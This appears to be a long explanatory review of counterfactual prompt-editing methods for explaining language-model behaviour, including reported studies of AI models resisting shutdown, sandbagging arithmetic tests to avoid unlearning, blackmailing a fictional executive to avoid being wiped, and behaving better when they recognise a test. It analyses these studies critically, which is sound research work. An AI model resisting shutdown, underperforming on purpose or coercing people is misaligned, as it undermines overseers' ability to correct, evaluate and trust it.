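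Other edits have unstable effects. A minor change of phrasing might change the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason. Karvonen and colleagues therefore describe each edit by its purpose, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and have another agent make a new edit from that description. About 10% of the claims fail this test too. In these cases, the output may still have depended on the exact wording of the original edit, but the description was too broad, because other edits that fit it don't have the same effect.

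The largest filter removes claims for which the investigator found only a vague statistical association. For Gemma, this filter and the balancing of true and false claims cut the number of claims from 4,433 to 1,637, and the other two filters cut it to 1,294. The final set overrepresents behaviours with simple explanations, so it would be a mistake to use it to estimate how often a model's odd behaviour has a simple cause.

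Even a one-word edit can be confounded. Asked to write a script introduction for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", Gemma invented a story about the actor's secret donations to charity. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the charity story. The investigator concluded that Gemma takes "gave" to mean a donation when the recipients are a definite group of people. But "gave the fans more than expected" is also a natural way to say that someone put on a good show, which "gave the crew" is not. The edit therefore changed both the recipients and the likely meaning of "gave". More replacements, such as "Neighbours" or "Viewers", could help separate the two explanations.

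### The result and the explanation of it

Each investigation produces measured rates and a written explanation of them. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or to leave out important details. Their paper explains randomNum in two ways. In the short version, Gemma relied on the parameter names "rather than tracing the arithmetic". In the longer version, Gemma's reply traces the arithmetic correctly, step by step, but its summary then contradicts those steps because the names override them.

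The longer version describes the replies better, but both versions are based on the same rates. "Override" also suggests that a right answer and a wrong one compete inside the network, which none of the edits tested. Karvonen and colleagues intend their explanations only as claims about behaviour, so "override" is best read as meaning that the final summary follows the names.

At least three internal processes are consistent with the results in the table. Two of them appeared in the first section. The network may rely on the names and never compute the highest value, or it may compute that value (max + min − 1) but have a stronger association with the names that outweighs it.

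The error may instead begin earlier, if the network misidentifies randomNum as a common JavaScript formula for random whole numbers as soon as it processes the function's first line. That formula multiplies by (max − min) before adding min, so its results lie between min and max. The network would then describe the formula's range correctly, but that description would be wrong for randomNum.

All three processes would make the error common with "max" and "min", less common with "upper" and "lower", and rare with "a" and "b". They differ in what a researcher would find inside the network. If the network doesn't compute the right value, for instance, a researcher can't correct the summary by changing activations to strengthen that value.

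The edits rule out some computations. If Gemma had derived the range from the arithmetic alone, renaming the parameters would not have changed its answer, because the arithmetic stayed the same. The answer did change, so the network's computation depends on the names in some way.

It can also be hard to guess how a piece of text produces its effect. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave models accounts of moral disputes and added a suggestion that the writer of the account was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered one model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%. By changing activations, they then traced a substantial part of its influence to the question and to filler such as line breaks and punctuation.

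### The case for a science of behaviour

Experiments on prompts may be worth doing even if they never reveal the internal computation. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that such experiments are a behavioural science in their own right. They distinguish *prompt engineering*, the search for a prompt that works, from *prompt science*, which varies prompts to discover and confirm regularities in what a model writes. One such regularity is that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy on mathematics problems. Anyone can test this claim without access to the model's weights, and the results could show it to be false. Holtzman and Tan point out that researchers discovered many of language models' best-known abilities by trying out prompts rather than by examining networks.

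Holtzman and Tan compare prompting with work inside the network using three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr. The highest level covers what a system does and why, the middle level covers the representations and procedures it uses, and the lowest level covers the physical parts that carry them out. They consider prompting strongest at the highest level and work inside the network strongest at the lowest, and they think both can contribute to the middle level.

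One of their examples shows how much prompting can reveal about the middle level. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Earlier researchers found that a model handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, much better than other shifts. A model that applied one general rule should do about equally well on every shift, so this result is evidence against such a rule. The difference may also reflect the influence of the training text. The model might have learned a separate table of letters for each common shift, or it might recognise whole enciphered words, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

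Holtzman and Tan's argument is a good answer to people who dismiss prompting as unscientific, but it doesn't make a finding about behaviour a mechanistic explanation, and they don't claim that it does. They call prompting and the study of a model's internals complementary, and they cite small networks that learned different procedures for the same kind of addition as a case where researchers need to look inside.

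Their argument is weaker when they welcome models' sensitivity to small changes in a prompt, because that sensitivity also makes it harder to say what an edit has shown. They are right that a comma that seems meaningless to a person may matter to a model, because commas predicted something in its training text, and that experiments can discover this. But if a comma can change the output, so can any accidental difference between two versions of a prompt. CHIVE's filters exist largely for this reason.

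### Finding the words behind an unwanted output

Many people who use language models need to know only which parts of the prompt affect the output, which is a practical argument for behavioural study. For example, a company whose chatbot occasionally writes something offensive wants to know which part of the prompt to change. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, developed a method for such cases. The user chooses a program that scores replies for a property such as toxicity or political leaning, a way to combine the scores of many replies, and a threshold for the combined score. A *prompt-counterfactual explanation* is a set of words or sentences in the prompt that brings the combined score across the threshold when all of them are masked, but not when only some are.

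In one example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote 100 stories from the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog", and their average sentiment was negative. Removing "horrible" made the average positive, so the word counts as an explanation for the negative sentiment. But many of the new stories were still negative. If the user had asked for a prompt that almost never leads to a very negative story, removing "horrible" would not have been enough, and the search might have found no explanation. Whether a word counts as an explanation therefore depends on the score and threshold the user picks.

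The search first masks each part of the prompt separately, then tries combinations of the parts that weren't enough alone. This lets it find redundant passages that leave-one-out masking misses. In a long prompt about rights and dog ownership, for example, masking two sentences together cut the negative-sentiment score of Llama-3.1-8B's stories from 0.96 to 0, though masking either sentence alone wasn't enough.

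Some of the explanations are hard to believe. OLMo, a model with one billion parameters, wrote articles from the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation". A classifier judged 8 of 10 articles right-leaning. Replacing "Trump" with underscores lowered the count to 0, but replacing the word "to" lowered it almost as much, to 1. Since "to" has no political content, the underscores may have made the headline strange enough to change what OLMo wrote, much as placeholders made inputs abnormal in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's tests.

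Goethals and colleagues got better evidence from headlines they had not used before. They picked 100 that contained many of the 20 words that appeared most consistently in the explanations. Of OLMo's articles for these headlines, 49.8% leaned right, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. When they replaced those words with synonyms, the share fell to 31.4%. The headlines contained no underscores, so strange-looking input can't explain the difference. However, they didn't try replacing 20 other words with synonyms, so some of the fall may come from rewording the headlines at all, rather than from replacing those particular words.

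They did run a comparison of this kind for the story prompts. Paraphrasing the sentences named in the explanations lowered the average score for negative sentiment from 0.39 to 0.28, and paraphrasing randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31. Most of the reduction therefore came from paraphrasing any sentence, whether or not an explanation named it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, because in about a third of cases the randomly chosen sentence was also in an explanation. Without the comparison, though, readers could have credited the explanations with the whole reduction.

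### Behaviour that prompt edits cannot easily reach

If a model leans the same way whatever the prompt, masking words will not change the result, and the search will find no explanation. To Goethals and colleagues, this suggests that the leaning comes from the model and not the wording. But they stopped each search after 60 seconds, so a search can also find nothing because it ran out of time, as happened with a few of the story prompts.

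CHIVE is similarly limited to explaining behaviour that some edit to the prompt will change. In a commentary added to *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the announcement, one CHIVE author discusses harder cases. Suppose a model refrains from seriously harming someone because it has recognised that the situation is a test, but never writes this down. The obvious experiment is to make the situation more realistic and see whether the model behaves worse, but it is very difficult to write a convincing scenario in which a model has the chance to kill someone.

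The commentary's other case is a model that knowingly gives answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice. An experimenter could easily edit the prompt but could not count the flawed answers before and after.

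## The same change in different models and contexts

Renaming the parameters "max" and "min" cut Gemma's error rate from 87% to 3% in one script, under one definition of the error. Another model might never have made the mistake, so renaming them would have changed nothing. The same edit can have a large effect in one experiment and none in another because the rates before and after it depend on the model, the rest of the context, the exact wording and how the experimenter scores the replies.

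### When the model can answer from memory

Suppose two models read a passage that names Berlin as the capital of Germany, and both then answer "Berlin" with a probability of 0.98. Without the passage, the first model still gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.97, because its training text contained the fact many times. The second model, trained almost entirely on computer code, gives it only 0.20. Deleting the passage therefore lowers the probability by 0.01 in the first model and by 0.78 in the second, even though their original answers and probabilities were the same.

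The small drop doesn't show that the first model ignored the passage. The model may copy the answer from the passage and use its memory only as a backup, like the duplicate document in the section on deletion. Changing "Berlin" to "Munich" would show whether the model can copy from a passage that contradicts its memory. But the original passage didn't contradict its memory, and the model may process the two passages differently.

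The output alone can't show whether a model read an answer in its input or recalled it from training, so Yu, Xing and colleagues looked in the activations for signs that a passage was also in the model's training data (*The Attribution Blind Spot*, 2026).

They gave each of nine models (versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen) 250 short passages from Wikipedia. Half dated from before March 2017, and the researchers assumed the models had seen these in training. The other half dated from after February 2018, and the researchers treated them as new to the models. They ran each model once with each passage and once without it. For each of several layers, they summarised the difference between the two runs' activations at the last token as a single number. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from these numbers which group a passage belonged to.

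The classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random passage from the first group above a random one from the second. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across the nine models. A classifier that used only the models' outputs, including how much the generated text changed when the passage was present, averaged 0.58. The most informative layer was the 18th of 32 in a Mistral model and the 28th of 32 in a Llama model, so the best layer to examine in one model may be the wrong one in another.

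Yu and colleagues say their method doesn't certify which source an individual reply used. If a passage was in the training data, the model may be able to recall it, but it can also use the copy in its context. The classifier detects a difference between two groups of passages, which doesn't show that the model recalled any of them.

The method may not detect exposure in training. Developers released all nine models in 2024, so the training data may well include Wikipedia pages from after February 2018. If so, the classifier could be separating older articles from newer ones. Yu and colleagues matched the two groups by topic and got similar scores, but articles on the same topic can still differ in age. The method also scored well on a collection of books (0.84 to 0.97), but did no better than guessing on another set of Wikipedia passages. Yu and colleagues attribute that failure to differences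 in where the passages came from.

### Other text that repeats or outweighs the source

One way to keep memory out of an experiment is to ask about things that don't exist. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and organisations. The two tables in a pair disagreed on one fact, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions, A and B. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how the choice shifted:

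source preference = P(A | tables with named sources) − P(A | the same tables without them)

For instance, if naming a government agency as the source of table A raises the probability of answer A from 0.50 to 0.60, the preference is 10 percentage points. Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", 11 models still produced the same overall ranking of sources.

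This ranking did not hold under repetition. The researchers paired a government agency's table with a conflicting version from social media, and added support for the social media version in one of three ways.

| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference | Version the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two accounts | 33.9 points | Social media |
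| Two copies of the table, from the same account | 30.0 points | Social media |
| One copy of the table, with two accounts named above it | 6.2 points | Government |

Adding a second account had little effect unless it also added a second copy of the table, while a second copy from the same account still had an effect. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text, not to the number of sources that agreed. Testing only single copies would correctly show that the models favor the government's table, but would miss that one extra copy of the other table reverses this preference. The source labels still had some influence, because repetition had an even stronger effect when neither version had a named source. Telling the models that repetition alone should not affect their answer weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

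Other text can also hide an effect completely. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz asked Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors on behalf of a company in Myanmar. A legal review in the company's files revealed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance. Kimi added a warning about this to the email in 65% of runs. Changing the country to Sweden lowered the rate only to 59%, a difference that chance could explain. When the researchers removed several other reasons for concern, including signs that the company had misled investors, the rate for the Myanmar version fell to 19%. Changing the country to Sweden then lowered it to 3%. The country did affect how often Kimi added a warning, but the other reasons had been enough to produce most of the warnings without it.

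The recipient mattered more. With the same files, Kimi included the warning in 88% of emails to the company's board and 11% of emails to its landlord. Another model, DeepSeek v3.2, never included it in the original setting. Deleting text could not have lowered a rate of zero, so the same experiment on DeepSeek would have shown no dependence on the legal review.

### Position, wording and scoring

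Many models favour an answer because of where it appears. Schuster and colleagues presented every pair of tables in both orders, because with only one order they could have mistaken a preference for the first table for a preference for its source. Models with a stronger preference for one position showed weaker source preferences, probably because little else can change the choice of a model that nearly always picks the first option.

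Seemingly trivial features of a prompt can have similar effects. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which changing only the formatting greatly changed accuracy, and others in which option order and question phrasing strongly affected models' answers to surveys about politics and values.

Some of the models' apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the variation between templates arose because the scoring programs failed to recognize correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. When another language model judged the answers, scores varied much less.

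*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test that scores only the model's final answer line. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, or adding four worked examples to the prompt, can change what the model puts on that line. Across ten models, the gap in scores between the best and worst prompt styles had a median of 7 percentage points and a maximum of 40.

On another cybersecurity test, changing the scoring method reversed the ranking of two models. One method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed answers, and the other grades the answer that the model writes. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by the first method and 45.7% by the second, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%. The measured effect of an edit to the input may also depend on the scoring method.

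### The shutdown experiments

Wording, placement, scoring and the choice of model all complicate the dispute about whether AI systems resist shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported that some models had interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of simple maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) then investigated the cause of this behaviour in a similar simulated environment.

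In this environment, the model requests problems one at a time and must submit all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a notice that the next request will shut the machine down, which would leave the task unfinished. Google DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if the model made that request as its next action. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version.

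| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clarified instruction, which gives shutdown priority over everything else | 100% |
| Clarified instruction, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the task is finished | 100% |

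OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown under the clarified instruction, with or without the warning about replacement. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and Google DeepMind expects that a larger sample might contain some failures.

The 7% in the first row is low partly because Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save its work, which the strict definition counts as non-compliance. The other 93% of runs were therefore not all attempts to resist shutdown. The clarified instruction set a priority and also told Gemini to keep making requests, because the researchers had noticed that it sometimes made none, believing this was how to accept the shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from explaining to Gemini what compliance looks like.

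Palisade's full study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Resistance varied widely between models and depended on how strongly and clearly the prompt told them to allow shutdown. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials, even when the prompt explicitly told them not to.

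The position of the instruction also mattered. Developers can put instructions in the *system prompt*, which comes before the user's first message. Models generally learn to give it more authority than the user's messages, but the models in the Schlatter study were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction in the system prompt than in the user's message. Testing only one position would have given a misleading estimate for the other.

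Palisade counted only successful interference, so a model that explored its surroundings and then accepted the shutdown would pass Palisade's test but fail Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's stricter definition can only make a model look less compliant, which means it can't explain why Google DeepMind ended up with no resistance while Palisade still found some.

In one prompt, which Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quotes, Palisade told models that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Wording of this kind reduced resistance but often didn't eliminate it. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. The environment was the same, so the difference came from the prompts. The explicit instruction to keep making requests may have helped, and so may telling the model not to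 worry about the maths, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

The choice of models may explain more of the gap. Google DeepMind tested its clarified instruction on three models, while Schlatter and colleagues also studied others, such as Grok 4 and GPT-5. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied fully, but we can't infer from that how Grok 4 would respond to the same prompt.

A small replication supports the claim about wording. In a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, a participant tested o4-mini using Palisade's code and its looser definition of compliance. When the system prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, the model interfered with shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs. Palisade had reported 23.4% for the same model and condition, but with so few runs, chance could explain much of the gap. With prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's, o4-mini interfered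 in none of another 100 runs.

The clarified prompts also work outside the environment where Google DeepMind developed them, at least for this model. But the replication changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the questions together, so it doesn't show which change prevented the interference. A hundred runs without interference are also compatible with a true interference rate of up to about 3%.

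### What the edits say about motive

Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance. The user had told the model to finish the problems and to allow shutdown, without making clear which took priority. The resistance disappeared when the instructions made the priority clear, and also when shutdown came after the task, so that the two instructions no longer conflicted. Google DeepMind treats this as evidence against a drive for self-preservation, but allows that a mild preference might remain.

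A critic in the discussion under Google DeepMind's post draws a different conclusion from the same results. Staying switched on is useful for almost any task, so a capable model pursuing one has a reason to avoid shutdown. This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals can make the same intermediate steps useful. The critic argues that Gemini may reason this way but give an explicit instruction more weight. If so, Gemini following the instruction would not show that the reasoning was absent.

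One of the post's authors replies that they think the results can be explained by models avoiding shutdown because it would interrupt their current task. The author sees no evidence that the models try to preserve themselves whatever the task, though the experiments don't rule this out. The critic thinks the behaviour could be dangerous either way, because if every new task gives a model a reason to avoid shutdown, the behaviour will keep coming back even if no wish to survive carries over between tasks.

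Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as worrying. The author is less concerned about goals that come from the prompt, because developers can add constraints to the same prompt and tell the model to prioritise them. The critic expects each constraint to fix only one unwanted behaviour, and doubts that developers can anticipate them all.

A simplified example shows what the edits can't determine. Suppose a language model resists shutdown when the pull of its unfinished task, plus any general preference for staying on, is stronger than the instruction to allow shutdown. A vague instruction has a strength of 2 and a clear one has a strength of 6. Model A has no general preference for staying on, and model B has a small one.

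| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pull of the unfinished task | 4 | 3 |
| General preference for staying on | 0 | 1 |
| Vague instruction, task unfinished | Resists (4 against 2) | Resists (4 against 2) |
| Clear instruction, task unfinished | Complies (4 against 6) | Complies (4 against 6) |
| Vague instruction, task finished | Complies (0 against 2) | Complies (1 against 2) |

The two models behave identically in all three experiments, so the edits can't distinguish a weak general preference from none. They would reveal a strong one, since a model with a preference of 7 would not follow even the clear instruction.

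The warning about replacement was meant to bring out such a preference, but Google DeepMind added it only to the instruction that already produced full compliance. Suppose the warning doubles model B's preference to 2. The total rises to 5, which is still less than the instruction's force of 6, so B still complies. If the instruction's force were 4.5, the warning would make B resist while A continued to comply. Adding the warning to the wording that gave 84% compliance would therefore have been a more sensitive test, because compliance could have visibly fallen.

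Gemini may also have mistaken the shutdown notice for part of the challenge. This possibility appears in its written reasoning in 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction, and in 89% of the much smaller number with one. Such a mistake would be different from uncertainty about which instruction takes priority or an attempt to survive. The clarified instruction could have removed this misunderstanding as well as the conflict between the two instructions.

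UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, makes the same point about alarming behaviour in general. A model might delete important material because its instructions conflict or it has misunderstood something, rather than because it is deliberately acting against what people want.

A later study, Kroiz and Singh's *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, applied the same kind of edit to *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Models were given a document saying that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50% in arithmetic, and would erase its knowledge of the subject. DeepSeek R1, which can score almost 100%, scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. In its reasoning, R1 often quoted a line in the prompt about finding out whether it could be deployed, and concluded that the user wanted a low score.

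The researchers removed that line, made the document longer and marked the passage about consequences as one for models to ignore. The share of runs with low scores fell to 6.5%. In a second version, which moved the consequences into a log of past changes, it fell to 4.2%, close to the rate of ordinary mistakes. Similar edits reduced the share for OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero. Kroiz and Singh conclude that confusion about the user's wishes fully explains both models' low scores.

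The edits don't fully support that conclusion, because both versions made the consequences less prominent as well as clarifying what the user wanted. A model that had underperformed to avoid those consequences might have stopped underperforming for that reason. A better test would change only the consequences of a high score.

Nobody has an independent record of a model's motive to check such conclusions against, so *Model Incrimination*, a paper on how to investigate suspicious behaviour, relies on agreement between independent experiments. Two edits that both make the instructions clearer add little support to each other, because either one could override a weak preference for staying on or being deployed.

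## Experiments on the model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Like everything a model writes, this text becomes part of the context for what follows, so experimenters can treat a sentence of reasoning much as they would a sentence in a document. They can delete it, reword it, or end the text just before it and let the model continue.

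A chain of thought reads like an explanation of the answer that follows, but it may not describe the computation that produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes *plausible* explanations, which people find coherent and understandable, from *faithful* ones, which reflect the computation behind the output. People can judge plausibility by reading an explanation, but not faithfulness. Experiments on the written reasoning test whether the answer depends on what the model wrote, which is a narrower question than whether the reasoning is faithful.

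### Direct and total effects

Unlike a document, reasoning is text the model wrote in response to the prompt, so a change to the prompt would normally change the reasoning too. Anyone who edits the prompt has to decide whether to keep the old reasoning or let the model write it again.

Suppose the prompt is "A crate holds 12 bottles. Maria buys 3 crates and gives away 4 bottles. How many does she have left?" The model writes "She buys 3 × 12 = 36 bottles" and answers 32. An experimenter then deletes the first sentence of the prompt. The probabilities below are invented.

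| Prompt | Reasoning | Probability of answering 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Original | 0.98 |
| Without the crate sentence | Original | 0.98 |
| Complete | Written again | 0.98 |
| Without the crate sentence | Written again | 0.05 |

The *direct effect* of a source is the change in the output when the source is edited but the reasoning stays fixed. Here it is 0.98 − 0.98 = 0, because the number 36 is already in the context and the model only has to subtract 4. The *total effect* is the change when the model reasons again from the edited prompt. Here it is 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93, because the model can no longer work out that Maria bought 36 bottles.

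Someone who saw only the direct effect could conclude that the crate sentence didn't matter. Nguyen's self-attribution fallacy is a mistake of this kind.

### Estimating the total effect from a graph

Measuring a total effect requires generating the reasoning many times for every source. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) instead try to estimate the total effect from direct effects, using a method called CAGE.

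CAGE treats each sentence of the prompt and of the model's output as a point in a graph, with arrows from earlier sentences to later ones. For every sentence the model wrote, an existing attribution method scores all the sentences before it. One such method is leave-one-out, with each sentence blanked out instead of deleted. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the arrows into each written sentence add up to 1. It then multiplies the weights along every path from a prompt sentence to the answer, and adds up the paths:

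total(s → t) = w(s → t) + sum over sentences r written between them of [total(s → r) × w(r → t)]

In the bottle example, suppose 0.9 of the direct influence on the answer comes from the written line "3 × 12 = 36", 0.1 from the sentence about Maria and none from the sentence about the crate. Suppose also that each of the two prompt sentences has an influence of 0.5 on the written line. The crate sentence's total influence on the answer is then 0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the Maria sentence's is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. A method that counted only direct influence would give the crate sentence a score of 0.

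Walker and Ewetz tested this on four small Llama and Qwen models. In one test, they put "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of school maths problems, then measured the fraction of original sentences that received close to an equal share of the credit. With the blanking method and Llama 3 8B, CAGE raised this fraction from 0.26 to 0.44. It did better than direct scores in 17 of 20 combinations of model and scoring method, and slightly worse in the other three. They also removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and tracked how quickly the original output became less likely. CAGE did better in all of these comparisons.

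The gains suggest that CAGE recovers some of what direct scores leave out, but it relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that influence passes along the arrows in proportion to their weights, and it treats a sentence that made the answer less likely as having no influence. Because the weights of the arrows into each sentence must add up to 1, the graph also cannot represent parametric knowledge. Even if the model has memorized an answer, CAGE divides all the credit for it among the sentences of the prompt. Most importantly, the graph describes only the text the model wrote, and the total effect depends on what the model would have written from a different prompt.

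The arrows are also easy to overinterpret. When a model had to list three of the five facts in a prompt, CAGE's scores for the second and third items gave some credit to the fact the model had listed first. Walker and Ewetz take this as a sign that the model keeps track of what it has listed to avoid repeating it. But the first item also set a pattern for the others to follow, which could produce the same credit. Elsewhere they make the safer claim that CAGE traces influence through the text and does not directly interpret the model's internal computation.

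### Which sentences change the answer

The more direct approach is to have the model generate its reasoning again from a chosen point. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) did this for every sentence in 20 chains of thought. These were a correct and an incorrect solution to each of ten competition maths problems, averaging 144 sentences per solution. The main experiments used DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model.

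To measure the importance of a sentence S, they first cut the reasoning just before S and had the model continue to a final answer 100 times. They then cut it just after S and did the same. When the model continues from before S, it often writes S again in slightly different words, and those runs can't show what happens without it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the runs in which the replacement sentence T had a different meaning, as judged by a numerical measure of similarity. The *counterfactual importance* of S is the difference between the two sets of final answers:

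importance(S) = D_KL[answers without S, where T differs in meaning ‖ answers with S]

D_KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions p and q, it is the sum over all answers a of p(a) × log(p(a)/q(a)), which is zero when the distributions match. Suppose a model answers a problem with either 19 or 20. It answers 19 in 40% of runs without S and in 90% with S. The importance of S is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. This number doesn't show whether S made the answer better or worse.

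Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier", scored higher on average than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counts four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits and gets 20. This is wrong because the first 6 needs only three binary digits, 110. In its 13th sentence, the model starts to convert the number to decimal instead, and it then gets 419,430 and the right answer, 19. The chance of a correct answer had been falling since the 6th sentence and jumped at the 13th.

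An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, gives the opposite ranking. By this measure, calculations mattered most and the 13th sentence in the example seemed not to matter, because deciding to convert a number helps little if the model has to answer before converting it.

The two results are compatible. Once the written reasoning includes a plan to convert to decimal, the model almost always does the conversion. If an experimenter removes one line of arithmetic, the model soon writes another that leads to the same number. A sentence can therefore get a low score even though the calculation in it is necessary, just as either of two duplicate documents can be removed without loss while the other is present.

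The choice of problems also affects how important a sentence appears. Bogdan and colleagues picked problems that the model solved in 25 to 75% of attempts. If the model always solved a problem, every continuation would reach the same answer and no sentence would have any importance by this measure, even if the solution relied heavily on a good plan.

Bogdan and colleagues also tried to isolate direct effects between sentences. They left the text unchanged but blocked all attention from later text to one sentence, then measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The results agreed only loosely with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider these correlations substantial, given that the two methods measure different things and one is noisy. But a sentence can still easily rank high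 on one measure and low on the other, so a claim that a sentence in the reasoning was important needs the same qualifications as a claim about a sentence in the prompt.

### Statements of motive in a blackmail scenario

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a motive stated in a model's reasoning before a harmful act led to the act, as readers would naturally suppose. It used a scenario from earlier research at Anthropic, in which the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. Emails in the inbox show that Kyle, an executive, will wipe the model at 5pm and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair, and their reasoning may include lines such as "My primary goal is survival".

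For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and resampled from every sentence 100 times. At first, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important. One reason is that models repeat themselves. If resampling removes a sentence that states the model's plan, the model may state the plan three sentences later, so the removal seems to have had little effect.

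Macar and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They counted how many times they had to resample before an idea stopped reappearing, which they call its *resilience*. They also calculated a stricter importance score, using only runs in which nothing similar to the deleted sentence appeared later. Plans scored higher than other sentences on this measure. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If the only possible outcomes were blackmail and no blackmail, a divergence of 0.002 would correspond to a fall in the blackmail rate from 60% to about 57%.

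They conclude that these statements are more like rationalisations than causes. They also call this a null finding and don't claim it settles whether self-preservation influences the models.

That caution is right, because deleting the statement leaves the threat in place. The prompt still contains the emails about the wipe and an instruction to consider what the assistant's situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The experiment shows that the blackmail hardly depends on the sentence "My primary goal is survival". Testing whether it depends on the threat of a wipe would require editing the emails. Dividing the sentences into types also makes the result look clearer than it is. One of the researchers' examples of a plan is to threaten Kyle with exposure "unless he cancels the wipe". The purpose of such a plan is survival, even though it is classified as a plan and not as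 a statement about self-preservation.

### Inserted sentences and resampled ones

Researchers often test a chain of thought by inserting a sentence they wrote themselves. Macar and colleagues compared this with inserting sentences sampled from the model. To add doubt at some point in the reasoning, they sampled many possible next sentences and chose ones that expressed doubt. They call such a sentence *on-policy*, meaning that the model could plausibly have written it at that point. Handwritten sentences are off-policy, as are sentences from another model or from a different place in the same model's reasoning.

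Inserting off-policy sentences usually had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences the model had produced itself had larger and more consistent effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail completely. The same happened in a whistleblowing scenario.

The model's immediate response to the new sentence explains part of the difference. In the blackmail scenario, the model carried on as if nothing had changed after 25 to 28% of off-policy sentences, but after only 11% of resampled ones. For example, after the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this", one model went on discussing Kyle's keycard. But the immediate plan changed about as often with off-policy sentences (62 to 65% of cases) as with resampled ones (67%). Off-policy sentences may therefore often divert the model only briefly before it returns to its earlier plan.

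So an experiment with handwritten doubts could suggest that doubt has no effect on the model's decision, even when the model's own doubts have a large effect. The comparison doesn't fully explain this difference. A sentence that the model writes in context may fit in better than a stock phrase, but it may also add information by being more specific about the plan under discussion. As with CHIVE's edits to prompts, the effect depends on the particular wording, and a label such as "doubt" may be too broad.

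### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

Text in a prompt can also influence an answer through the reasoning without being mentioned there. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions for which the hint raised the share of answers choosing the hinted option by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

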